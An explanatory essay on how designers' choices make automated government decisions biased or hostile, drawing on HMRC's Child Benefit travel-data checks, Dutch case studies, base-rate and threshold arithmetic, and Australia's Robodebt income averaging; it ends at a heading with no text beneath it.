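# Bias and hostile treatment in automated government decisions: how designers' choices become the system's behaviour

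## What is an automated government decision, and when is it hostile?

Governments use software to decide, or help decide, who receives a benefit, who owes a fine and whom officials should investigate. An automated decision is an official decision that software makes, or shapes so heavily that staff usually follow its output. The software may be a few lines of arithmetic or a large language model. In either case, its designers, in the broad sense, are all the people who determine how it behaves: ministers who set savings targets, lawyers and analysts who turn statutes into rules, contractors who write code, and managers who decide how many staff will check the results.

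Automated government decisions became a political issue because of their failures. Australia's Robodebt scheme billed welfare recipients for debts that many of them did not owe, and in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal the tax authority pursued parents as fraudsters. Critics of such systems tend to complain both that the system was biased and that it was cruel. A system can have either fault without the other, and the two enter at different stages between the database and a person's bank account.

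### One claim, from data to appeal

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so it often does not learn that a family has emigrated. In 2025 it began a large search of the Home Office's air travel records for claimants who had emigrated. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, reconstructed the process in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

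An imaginary mother in Belfast flew to Spain for a fortnight three years ago and came home through Dublin and across the land border. Airlines send passenger details to the Home Office before departure, so the records show who intended to fly, including people who then cancelled. The records do not cover the Irish land border, and HMRC's first rollout also left out ferries and trains. Her file therefore shows a departure but no return.

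A rule then turns the data into a finding. In a 2024 pilot, the Home Office compared its records with HMRC's list of claimants and reported those who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. Twelve weeks was the threshold, the point at which a case goes forward for action. The pilot covered the previous 12 months and would have missed her trip. The 2025 rollout covered the previous five years, a change HMRC had not planned and noticed only after it had begun the rollout.

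At this point in the pilot, experienced staff searched payroll records for signs that the claimant still had a job in Britain, which cleared 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. In the rollout, HMRC moved this check to the end of the process, so HMRC immediately stops the mother's payments and writes to her. Because she flew to a country in the European Economic Area (EEA), the letter is 14 pages long and has more than 70 questions. She has a month to send return tickets, a school letter, bank statements and a summary from her doctor. If she does not reply, HMRC ends her benefit. She can dispute the decision by requesting a "Mandatory Reconsideration", in which HMRC reviews the case, and after that she can appeal.

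HMRC suspended 23,794 claims in this way. By April 2026 it had confirmed 59% of them as eligible and 38% as fraudulent or incorrect, with the rest still open. (The press notice, the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, has a lower figure of "over 8000" eligible claimants, apparently because it leaves out those whom a later payroll check cleared.)

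A member of staff carried out each suspension, so HMRC was right in a narrow sense when it told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making. But few filters remained before suspension, such as those for dead claimants and for crown servants working abroad, and a match that passed them normally led to a suspension. This is partial automation, in which software picks the case and a person completes the step. Under full automation, nobody looks at a case unless the citizen objects.

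### Four kinds of system

The Child Benefit scheme is an example of data matching, which means comparing records from two sources and treating a mismatch as a sign of error or fraud. Mismatches have many innocent causes, and the cause is seldom clear from the records alone.

Fixed rules are simpler. A legislature or agency sets "if this, then that" conditions, and programmers copy them into code. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the Netherlands began to handle speeding this way in 1990. A roadside camera photographed the number plate, a central agency's computer used the file to issue a fine, and no official considered the case unless the driver appealed.

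A trained risk score is a number that estimates how likely a case is to be wrong or fraudulent. Developers usually produce it by fitting a model to past cases, each with inputs, such as age or length of claim, and a label, which is the outcome the model learns to predict. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to review, while staff make all the decisions. Nearly six weeks before that article, an MP had asked the department how many claims its AI models had referred for investigation. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it uses no such model to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. Both statements can be true, because a model can select claims for staff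 to review, and staff can then refer them for investigation.

People usually trust training labels more than they should. Suppose HMRC trained a model on the results of its travel-data enquiries. The label "ineligible" would cover families who had moved abroad, but probably also families who never answered a 14-page letter, and the model would learn to find both. Inputs carry a different risk, because an input can be a proxy for a characteristic the system does not use openly, as a postcode can be for ethnicity. In the travel data, a missing return flight was partly a proxy for living in Northern Ireland.

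An agency that uses a prompted language model needs neither a formula nor its own training data. An official writes a prompt, which is an instruction in ordinary words, and attaches the case file. The model returns text, such as a summary or a recommendation. The prompts "List the inconsistencies in this application" and "List the evidence for this application" could produce very different accounts of the same person.

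### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an agency holds 100,000 claims and 2% of them are wrong (the base rate). The agency's system flags 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Correct claims | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
| All claims | 11,400 | 88,600 | 100,000 |

Of the 11,400 flags, 1,600 (14%) are right. The other 9,800 are false positives, correct claims that the system flags as wrong. People often confuse two measures of these errors. The false positive rate is the share of people with correct claims whom the system flags, here 10%. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people whose claims are correct, here 86%. Both figures are accurate, so a minister can quote the 10% while a claimant's lawyer quotes the 86%.

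In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of wrong claims that the system catches and *f* the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The low base rate is the main reason so many flags are wrong. If 20% of claims were wrong instead of 2%, the same system would be right in two flags out of three. At 2%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.6% for half the flags to be right.

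Real base rates are often this low. The Department for Work and Pensions put benefit fraud at 2.2% in an answer published by the UK Parliament, and HMRC estimates fraud and error in Child Benefit at 2.0%. HMRC's figure is a share of spending, not of claims, so it is only a rough guide to how many families are overpaid.

Against that background, the travel data worked rather well as a search tool, since 38% of the suspended claims were wrong. The comparable figure for the pilot was 54%. HMRC attributes the drop to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, which probably lowered the standard of proof. The National Audit Office also points to the lack of a payroll check, which led HMRC to suspend more eligible people's claims. The hit rate alone was not enough to decide whether HMRC should stop payments before asking claimants about their eligibility. HMRC took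 the pilot's results as support for immediate suspension, even though 39% of the claimants suspended in the pilot were not found to be ineligible.

### Harshness and inequality

The effect of a false positive on a person depends on what the flag triggers. Treatment is hostile when a system regularly resolves doubt, missing data and its own errors against the citizen. This definition doesn't depend on motive, so it can apply even if nobody at HMRC wished claimants harm. In the first rollout, HMRC treated a missing record of a return flight as absence and a claimant's silence as grounds for ending the benefit. The burden of proof, the duty to show that a claim or debt is right, fell on claimants whose income had already stopped.

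When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it restored the payroll check as the first step and gave claimants a month to answer before any suspension. The scheme still relied on Home Office travel data, which now included ferry and rail crossings. A wrong match now means some paperwork for an eligible family, whereas under the old version the family also lost the benefit until HMRC restored and backdated the payments.

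Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, uses the consequences of false positives to judge whether a welfare system supports people or controls them. He compares six American systems. Los Angeles County uses a model to find people at risk of homelessness, and a false positive there presumably means the county pays to help someone who would have managed without it. Michigan's MiDAS system falsely accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment benefit fraud, and those people suffered the consequences. Six cases cannot show how common each pattern is, but the test is useful because an outsider can apply it without knowing anything about the code.

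Agencies have good reasons to check claims. HMRC reasoned that questioning a flagged group, which it put at under 1% of recipients, was less of a burden than periodically asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility. Unchecked errors also cost public money, and HMRC counts £60 million in gross savings from the first rollout. But these reasons do not justify leaving claimants without money while the agency checks.

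A system is biased if it systematically treats groups differently in a way that the purpose of the decision does not justify. Child Benefit is meant to treat residents and emigrants differently, so that difference alone is not bias.

The Dutch speeding fines were equally harsh to everyone. Driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit brought a fixed fine whatever the circumstances. Under the old procedure, the public prosecutor might reduce the fine if a driver could show that a traffic sign had been missing. Bovens and Zouridis report that the new law no longer allowed this. Drivers, rich or poor, had to pay the full fine even when the state had made a mistake.

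Their example of the opposite case, mild but unequal treatment, is the Dutch student grants office before computers. Its officials knew many of their students and sometimes rang to ask how they were getting on. They also occasionally decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A program with that rule would be biased even if it paid promptly and gave every applicant the benefit of the doubt.

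HMRC's first rollout had both faults. Eligible people in Northern Ireland were more likely than others to look like emigrants, for reasons unrelated to the purpose of the benefit. About 800 of the 23,794 claimants lived there, roughly 3%, which is close to the region's share of the UK population. That count is little help in judging the size of the effect without the false positive rate in each region. The 14-page letter is more debatable. HMRC had a reason for the extra questions, because some people who move to Europe keep their entitlement under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. But it sent the long form to everyone who had travelled to an EEA country, whatever their nationality or immigration status, while travellers to other places got six pages.

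### From the caseworker to the system builder

Someone other than the official handling the claim decided that the letter should have 70 questions. Bovens and Zouridis explain how that kind of power moved away from the officials who handle cases. The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees who deal with citizens in person and have considerable discretion over what each one gets. In the Dutch grants office, such officials once judged every application. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. Automating one step forced the office to standardise the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials were mostly pressing a button to accept the computer's proposal. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. After a detailed new law in 1986, staff typed in forms and the computer decided.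 By the late 1990s students were beginning to enter their own data, and the office was turning into a system-level bureaucracy, in which no official handles an individual case unless someone complains or objects.

As decisions were automated, discretion passed to the people who define vague terms, choose which databases to link and turn a statute into a decision tree. When the designers of the grants system translated the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, they picked one reading of the law, which an administrative court later rejected. At HMRC, operations staff, analysts and policy officials made a similar choice at a workshop in May 2025. They agreed to move the payroll check because the temporary staff they expected to use lacked the experience to carry it out. HMRC brought back a simplified version of the check that autumn and automatically restored 5,327 payments, more than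 a caseworker deciding individual cases could have stopped by misjudgement.

The old discretion was not especially fair. The head of the grants office once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Modern caseworkers are inconsistent in less obvious ways. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel and Das (2026) found that staff in a homelessness service overrode the recommended decision most often on Mondays and early in the financial year. Bovens and Zouridis grant that software removes this kind of arbitrariness, but they worry that rigid rules are arbitrary in another way, since they ignore facts that should count. Dedyaev adds that a caseworker could soften a rule for one person, whereas softening a coded rule means redesigning the system.

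If designers now hold the discretion, much of the bias also enters through their choices. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished three sources of bias in computer systems. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, such as the assumption about girls and sewing, and designers can carry it into code without noticing. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools, such as flight records that cannot show a return by road. Emergent bias appears only in use, often because a system is applied to people its designers did not have in mind. HMRC's long form fits that description, because staff wrote it to settle claims under the withdrawal agreement but it went to people who had been on holiday.

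## How do designers' attitudes and incentives enter a system?

Somebody at HMRC decided that a missing return flight counted as an absence. Any system that checks claims depends on about nine such decisions, and designers make nearly all of them before the first file arrives. Two imaginary designers can show how attitude affects each one. They work for the same agency, under the same law, on a system to find wrongly paid benefits, and both want to catch fraud. The suspicious designer assumes that many claimants cheat and that honest ones can easily prove it. The neutral designer relies on the measured fraud rate and counts a wrongly stopped payment as a loss.

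| Choice point | Suspicious designer | Neutral designer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Recover as much money as possible | Pay everyone the amount they are entitled to |
| Label | Any case an investigator thought worth opening | Cases that a full check, and any appeal, confirmed as wrong |
| Training data | Past investigations | A random sample of claims |
| Inputs | Anything that raises the hit rate | Accurate data that bears on entitlement |
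| Threshold | Low, because only staff time counts as a cost | Higher, because harm to the citizen counts too |
| Missing data | A sign that the claimant is hiding something | A reason to ask |
| Burden of proof | Payment stops until the claimant proves entitlement | Payment continues until the agency proves an error |
| Penalty | Automatic, and the same for mistakes and fraud | Repayment for mistakes, a penalty only for proven intent |
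| Errors reported and fixed | Missed fraud | Missed fraud and wrongful flags |

The neutral choices have a price. They take more staff time per case, and some wrong payments will continue for weeks longer.

### The goal, the label and the data

A designer can write a system's goal as a quantity to maximise. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) does this for agencies that can check only some applicants. The quantity may be recipients' welfare or the agency's own payoff, and versions of the same algorithm can maximise either. Even an agency that maximises recipients' welfare has to check some claims, because it needs truthful answers to get money to the right people. We therefore can't tell much about a designer's attitude from the fact that an agency checks claims.

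Participants at a workshop on accountable software pointed out that decisions about what to measure, including the choice of label, often contain policy judgements that then pass for objective facts inside the algorithm (*Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop*, 2026). For example, Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi, who studied Peru's household targeting system, argue that officials who turn poverty into data also help define who deserves support, according to LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees*.

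In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* (2019), Philip Alston, the UN's independent expert on poverty, examined how governments use digital systems to run welfare. He cites a Dutch submission that attributed much welfare fraud to confusion, complicated rules and errors that people could not correct. If the submission is right, the label "fraud" covers many people who merely have trouble with forms.

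Training data can mislead even when investigators correctly label every claim they check. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 claims, of which 2% are wrong. Investigators have checked 1,000 claims in the north and found 20 wrong, and checked 100 in the south and found 2 wrong. If the developers treat every unchecked claim as correct, the north seems to have ten times the south's error rate, and the model will send investigators back there. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) warns that rules learned from data reproduce historical inequalities, even where experts can inspect the rules. A random sample would reveal that the two districts have similar error rates, but about 98% of the checks would fall on people whose claims are correct, which is a fair objection.

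*AI Mismatches* (2025) compares two fraud-detection products from one company. The product for financial fraud uses high-quality data, while Fraud Detect, the product for public benefits, uses less reliable sources, including social media, credit reports and housing records. Fraud Detect automatically denies or suspends applications that it classes as fraudulent, although one would expect less reliable data to lead to more cautious action.

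### The threshold

A designer can derive the threshold for a risk score from what right and wrong flags are worth. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is wrong, *B* the net gain from catching a wrong claim, and *C* the cost of wrongly flagging a correct one. Flagging the claim gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. It pays on average when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

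Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, so the threshold is

*p*\* = *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If catching a wrong claim saves €3,000 and a wrongful flag costs the agency €100 of staff time, then *p*\* is 100/3,100, or about 3%. About 97 of every 100 claims at that score are correct, yet the agency breaks even by flagging them all. If the agency also counted €2,000 for the harm a stopped payment does to an innocent claimant, such as rent arrears and an expensive loan, *C*, the cost of a wrongful flag, would rise to €2,100 and *p*\* to 2,100/5,100, or about 41%.

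The model, the data and the law are the same in both cases. A designer who leaves the harm out has valued it at zero, even if nobody wrote that down. An outsider can also use the threshold to calculate the implied cost of a wrongful flag, since *C* = *B* × *p*\*/(1 − *p*\*). An agency that acts at 10%, with the same €3,000 at stake, behaves as if a wrongful flag cost €333. Subtracting staff time leaves €233 for the harm to the citizen. This calculation only works if the score is a true probability and the agency chose its threshold by weighing these amounts.

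Suspicion can also inflate a designer's estimate of *p*. In the earlier example of 100,000 claims, 14% of the flags were right. A designer who mistakenly believed that 20% of all the claims were wrong would estimate that 67% of the flags were right, and would stop payments even with the threshold at 41%. This mistake is easier to correct than an undervalued *C*, because an agency can measure its base rate. Alston concluded from his country visits and other cases that governments frequently overstate the scale of welfare fraud and error.

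Some agencies have no such threshold and check as many of the highest-scoring cases as their staff can handle. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) analysed mathematically how strict ranking affects who gets scarce help, such as housing. As the budget shrinks, the ratio between two groups' chances of help can grow without limit, even if officials treat everyone of the same rank alike. The same mathematics should apply to investigations. If one group fills the top ranks, an agency that cuts the number of checks will concentrate them on that group.

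Governments seldom ask the public how much weight to give a wrongful refusal. Sebastian Jilke and Elizabeth Bell surveyed 2,250 Americans on this question and described the results in *What Does the Public Actually Think About the Access-Fraud Tradeoff?*, a guest post on Donald Moynihan's newsletter. They asked how many ineligible people respondents would accept on a benefit programme if less paperwork let in 1,000 more eligible people. The average answer was about 192.

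Jilke and Bell take this as a sign of tolerance. It also means respondents considered one ineligible recipient about as bad as five eligible people going without. That makes *C* 0.192 times *B* in the formula, and *p*\* about 16%. The conversion is rough because the survey was about documents, not risk scores. Route Fifty's *How governments can balance fraud prevention with benefit accessibility* (2026) adds that 1,021 respondents would vote against reducing documentation requirements and 941 would vote for it, so a minority who gave high numbers may have pulled up the average.

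Republicans' answers to the survey also depended on its wording. Jilke and Bell randomly varied whether they asked about "welfare" or a named programme. Republicans would accept 3 ineligible people per 1,000 for "welfare" and 107 for unemployment insurance, which correspond to thresholds of about 0.3% and 10%. Democrats and independents gave similar answers whatever the programme was called.

### Missing data, proof and penalties

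Poor people are more likely to have blank fields in their records. Alston criticises designers for assuming that everyone can upload official documents, has a credit history or has readable fingerprints, which years of manual labour can wear away. If a designer treats blank fields as suspicious, the system will flag poor people more often.

A system does not have to cut off people who do not respond. Illinois requires many people on Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to join a managed care plan. Dedyaev reports that the state treats silence as consent. An algorithm picks a plan for anyone who does not choose one, and the choice becomes fixed after 90 days. This takes away some of the person's freedom, but claimants who did not reply in HMRC's first rollout lost the benefit altogether.

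Alston argues that digital welfare has in many ways reversed the burden of accountability. He says the state should answer to citizens for their standard of living, but citizens now have to convince the state that they deserve help. Researchers call the work of doing so administrative burden. Herd and Moynihan (2025), in *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net*, divide it into learning costs (finding out what exists and what it requires), compliance costs (time and paperwork) and psychological costs (the emotional effects of dealing with the state). HMRC's 14-page letter probably imposed all three. Herd and Moynihan add that the people with the greatest needs may struggle most, so the same burden of proof can be harder for them to meet.

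Herd and Moynihan (2023), in *Fewer Burdens but Greater Inequality?*, found that burdens in American programmes fell on average over three decades but became more unequal. In the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps), Jilke and Bell put fraud at 1% or less, while about 18% of eligible households receive nothing. Paperwork can't explain all of that 18%, since some people never apply for other reasons.

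Some evidence also supports designers who suspect applicants of fraud. Aman-Rana, Gingerich and Sukhtankar (2023), in *Screen Now, Save Later?*, studied document checks on American pandemic loans to businesses and estimate that the checks reduced fraud losses by at least $744 million. Borrowers with a chequered history were much more likely than others to ask for smaller loans to avoid the checks, which suggests that the paperwork did not trouble honest firms much. The result may not carry over to benefits, because a firm with a bookkeeper can produce documents more easily than a parent whose income has just stopped.

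Some states let food stamp recipients report less information between renewals of their claims. Fannin (2025), in *Can reducing administrative burdens increase benefit amounts?*, found that this lowered payment error rates and raised benefits. So the neutral designer's choice can sometimes also be the more accurate one.

An agency can deter cheating with frequent checks or large fines. It could check 10% of claims and fine cheats €1,000, or check 1% and fine them €10,000. A would-be cheat faces an expected fine of €100 either way, and the second policy costs less to run. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) shows mathematically why the two policies are not equivalent when checks can go wrong, assuming that harm to the wrongly accused grows faster than the penalty. If harm grew with the square of the fine, for example, the second policy would wrongly fine a tenth as many people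 but hurt each of them a hundred times as much. In the paper's simulation, the organisation running the checks does best by checking more often than is best for society, presumably because others bear part of the harm.

After launch, designers choose which errors to count and fix. Dedyaev argues that agencies can easily present money saved and violations detected as achievements, but prevented harm is harder to show. New York's labour department publicised a figure of more than $36 billion in "prevented fraud". When the state comptroller audited the department, it could not document the figure and refused to hand over the data needed to check it. In Michigan, officials presented the growth of a penalty fund as an achievement.

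Agencies can choose to measure the other side. Los Angeles County had a research laboratory evaluate its homelessness prevention programme. The designers of a Washington State programme for young people leaving foster care wrote down in advance which kind of error they would tolerate. Dedyaev found no such statement in his other five cases.

Most teams hear about missed fraud from ministers and auditors, and about wrongful flags only from people who manage to complain. If they fix only the errors they hear about most, the system gets harsher with each revision, even when every correction is right. The same can happen when officials revise a language model's prompt only after it gives answers that seem too lenient.

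### Attitude, incentive or indifference?

Designers may make a harsh choice because they assume that people cheat (attitude), because they gain from harshness, such as by meeting a savings target or earning a contractor's fee (incentive), or because nobody has counted the harm (indifference). The choice alone does not reveal the reason, but the remedy depends on it. If the cause is a savings target, a kinder minister will change little while the target stays in place.

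Attitude is the hardest to prove. The strongest evidence would be that a designer kept using a fraud rate well above the measured one, or kept a harsh rule after learning that it loses money. Comparing how claimants and richer people are treated would also help. Alston argues that governments impose conditions on welfare recipients that nobody would accept if they were first tried on the better-off. If an agency asks a company about gaps in its tax records but stops paying a claimant whose records have gaps, the data cannot explain the difference.

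Some scholars see burdens as deliberate policy. *Administrative Burden*, the article by Herd, Moynihan and Harvey that founded this field, argues that politicians often use burdens as "hidden politics", to get results without an open debate. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Moynihan and Herd highlight increased burdens hidden in the House budget bill* reports that the two applied this argument to a 2025 Republican bill, accusing its sponsors of making "opaque cuts" to health insurance through pointless paperwork while citing fraud. To outsiders, such paperwork looks the same whether its designers intended the cuts or never thought about them. A budget forecast that counted the loss of eligible people as a saving would be much better evidence of intent.

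Incentives are easier to trace than attitudes, because targets and contracts have dates and amounts. Investigators can check whether a target came before the design, and whether behaviour changed when the reward changed. Robodebt had a savings target, and the Dutch tax authority's fraud team had to bring in revenue. *Food Stamp Program Integrity Measures Will Lower Costs for States* (Terryberry, 2025), written for an American advocacy group that favours stricter checks, describes a current example. Under a new federal law, states must control their food-stamp error rates or pay part of the benefit costs. The law does not force states to be harsh, since Fannin found that asking less of recipients lowered error rates. If a state responds with more paperwork anyway, the incentive is only part of the explanation.

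*Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that government contractors often leave testing out of their proposals to keep their bids low. The pressure to bid low rewards carelessness, and the resulting errors could favour either citizens or the agency. Whether they end up hurting citizens depends on which errors the agency later notices.

Most of the evidence for indifference is that records are missing. The business case leaves out harm to citizens, and nobody knows how many flags were wrong. Alston complains that where governments analyse costs and benefits at all, they count only money and leave out dignity, autonomy and privacy. He also heard of departments going digital without significant policy discussion, because officials saw the change as purely administrative. *When policymakers add administrative burdens while expanding access*, by a former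 official of the US Office of Management and Budget, gives "benign neglect", a build-up of small unwitting decisions, as one of the two usual explanations for burdens.

Designers' responses to learning of the harm can help distinguish indifference from hostility. HMRC restored its payroll check within months and later began asking questions before suspending payments. This fits indifference better than settled hostility, though embarrassment would have led to the same changes. New York's refusal to give auditors its data is harder to attribute to inattention.

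### Does the software only apply the law?

Officials can defend a harsh system by saying that the legislature passed a harsh law and the programmers coded it. This defence works only if the code follows from the statute without further choices. For example, no programmer could have softened the fixed fines in the Dutch speeding law. In such cases the legislators are the designers who matter most.

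Escher and colleagues asked 15 small teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that advises debtors. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The text covered three kinds of debt (from fraud, family support and student loans), and a correct tool had to consider each separately. Only two of the 15 tools did. Several teams thought that bankruptcy would wipe out a fraud debt if the debtor enrolled in school.

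That part of the law was clear, but the exception that lets debtors escape student loans if repayment would cause "undue hardship" is vague. Of the nine teams without a law student, six simply asked users whether they faced undue hardship, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left the exception out, so its tool treated no student loan as forgivable.

The law students knew that courts had developed tests for hardship, but five of the six made those tests stricter so that a computer could apply them. Many replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have forgiven the loans of people with incomes above it. One team asked whether the user would be unable to afford food, water or minimal basic necessities, but judges have allowed debtors a little more, such as a television or a pet. The sixth student refused to automate the judgement and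 referred users to a lawyer.

Nobody in the study had a savings target or, as far as the transcripts show, a grudge against debtors. The tools became harsher because a clear-cut rule is easier to code than a judgement, and the rules that came to mind were strict. This is a separate cause of harshness, and it would operate even if all of an agency's designers were neutral.

Supporters of legal automation reply that such failures come from choosing vague laws, and that programmers can safely code clear ones, such as income tax. The 13 faulty tools count against this, since their errors were in the clear part. But the participants were students on a short task, whereas a government project has more time and may have professional testers. Even with more resources, lawyers and programmers may misunderstand each other. In the French agencies that *Catala* (2021) examined, lawyers write a specification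 that settles how to interpret the statute, and programmers code from it, often without looking at the statute again. The paper proposes a programming language that lets lawyers and programmers work side by side on the law and the code.

Some systems have contained rules that no legislature passed. Colorado's benefits software asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars". Escher and colleagues note that this word appeared in no legal text or supplementary guidance. Statutes also tend not to specify what score should trigger an investigation or what a blank field means. At HMRC, staff in a workshop put the payroll check last.

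Governments sometimes introduce automated systems without a law authorising them. Alston reports that India first introduced Aadhaar, its biometric identity system, without a legal framework, and that a Dutch system for scoring the risk of welfare fraud initially had no legal basis. He lists both, along with Australia's automated debt notices, as projects whose designers paid too little attention to legality.

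## How did Robodebt bill people who owed nothing?

Robodebt is the popular name for the automated debt notices that the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to reclaim benefits it believed it had overpaid, in some cases many years earlier. The scheme's central calculation was a division, so it needed no machine learning. The fullest account is the *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes that could compel witnesses to testify.

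The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, built Robodebt. The Department of Social Services was responsible for benefit policy.

### From a year's pay to a debt

Australians on benefits report their pay every fortnight, and the benefit shrinks as the pay rises. The tax office's figures are coarser. Employers tell it what they paid someone over a period, and they can give the period as the whole financial year even if the person worked for only part of it. The Royal Commission describes how Human Services turned these figures into debts:

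1. The system took the pay that an employer had declared to the tax office.
2. It compared this with the pay that the recipient had reported to Human Services.
3. If the two differed, the department wrote to the recipient, who had to go online and explain the gap.
4. If the recipient did not answer, did not explain the gap or accepted the employer's figure, the system divided the pay equally among the fortnights in the period. This is income averaging.
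5. Wherever the averaged pay was high enough to reduce that fortnight's benefit, the system recorded an overpayment. The department then demanded the money back and could add a 10% penalty.

Take a fruit packer who earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. The season ends, and for the other 13 fortnights of the year she earns nothing, claims benefit and correctly reports zero pay. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$26,000 that year. Suppose that benefit falls by 60 cents for every dollar of pay above A$150 a fortnight, and that the full benefit is at least A$510. (These rules are simplified.)

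| | Fortnights 1–13, working | Fortnights 14–26, on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged pay (A$26,000 / 26) | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | none, as she received no benefit | 0.6 × (A$1,000 − A$150) = A$510 |

Over the 13 fortnights on benefit, the false debt comes to 13 × A$510 = A$6,630, and the penalty raises the bill to A$7,293. If her employer had given the exact dates of the season, the system would have spread her pay over the fortnights she worked and found no debt.

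By contrast, a man who earns A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, claims benefit for half of it and hides his pay really does owe A$6,630. The yearly total, the benefit dates and the reported zeros are the same for both people, so no program could have used those records to tell them apart. Somebody had to look at a payslip or ask the employer.

Averaging is accurate for people with steady pay but not for casual and seasonal workers, who are likely to need a benefit that responds to each fortnight's income. Irregular work is not a sign of misreporting, so the scheme was biased as well as harsh.

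Answering the letter did not always help. If the fruit packer logged on, she would see her employer's name and A$26,000, her correct earnings for that year. Some recipients in this position confirmed the figure, as the letter instructed, but nobody had warned them that the department would then average it.

### What changed from the older checks

Human Services had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt, and had treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year it picked about 20,000 files with the largest gaps and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the gap remained, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, when the records didn't match, the department could simply divide the person's annual income evenly across fortnights and treat the result as proof of a debt.

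Compliance officers had long used averaging as a last resort, when a full investigation had produced nothing better. Under Robodebt, the department averaged the pay of people who had not answered a letter, without first searching for better information. Employers often still had the payroll records, and the department had legal powers to obtain them. The Social Security Act also tied benefits to a person's actual income in each fortnight, which an average does not show. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, two of its developers honestly believed that averaging under Robodebt was the same in principle as the older practice, because the department lacked better information in both cases.

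Recipients now had to do the investigating. They needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients did not want a former boss to learn that they had claimed benefits. The letters used phrases such as "You need to tell us", but the Royal Commission found that Human Services had not issued them under any of its legal powers to demand information. It also found no evidence that anyone had considered the grounds for the penalty, which required proof that the recipient had failed to report a change in income.

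Many people never saw the letter because Human Services wrote to the addresses it had on file, and some of the people it wrote to had left the benefit system years earlier. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. The designers could therefore have predicted that most debts would rest on averaging. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to bill 99,404 people, 76% of those it had put through the online system, but officials continued to call averaging a last resort.

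The savings depended on removing staff from the process. The designers wanted recipients to do everything online, so they deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters, and managers told compliance officers to direct recipients to the website. In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. It had not properly evaluated the pilots and did not plan to test the screens on users until 2017. The software sometimes deleted pay that people had already declared, and it could count the same wages twice if it failed to match an employer's name. The department eventually had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

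Services Australia's staff guide *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* lists four successive names for the programme, from "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" to "Check and Update Past Income", and averaging continued under all of them.

Earlier checks had covered one year at a time. Robodebt began with three past financial years, starting in 2010–11, and the government later added five more. Its designers apparently reasoned that hundreds of thousands of mismatches in old records must mean there was a great deal of unclaimed debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme considered this mistaken because a mismatch need not mean an overpayment, and because officers had already checked the most suspicious files from those years, which had probably yielded most of the money. A smaller share of the remaining files presumably involved real debts, so a careful designer would have required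 better evidence for them. In 2016 Parliament also removed a six-year limit on court action to recover benefit debts. The Commission recommended restoring it, since other debtors have such protection.

In the May 2015 budget, the government announced a package of welfare measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it through Robodebt. The plan called for about 867,000 reviews in three years, or 289,000 a year, but Human Services could investigate fewer than 30,000 a year by hand. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that the forecast relied on automatic averaging for everyone who failed to respond, and that the department could not reach the savings without it. Anyone who wanted to drop averaging after that May would have had to explain a budget shortfall of about A$1 billion.

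The political mood also encouraged suspicion of welfare recipients. Scott Morrison, who became Minister for Social Services in December 2014, said in January 2015 that he would be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". According to the evidence before the Royal Commission, welfare fraud was tiny. The Commission concluded that Morrison's language and the drive for savings had encouraged officials to develop proposals in the same spirit. His attitude to welfare recipients is hard to separate from the incentive to save money, because he expressed both in the same interviews and meetings.

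### How averaging vanished from the Cabinet proposal

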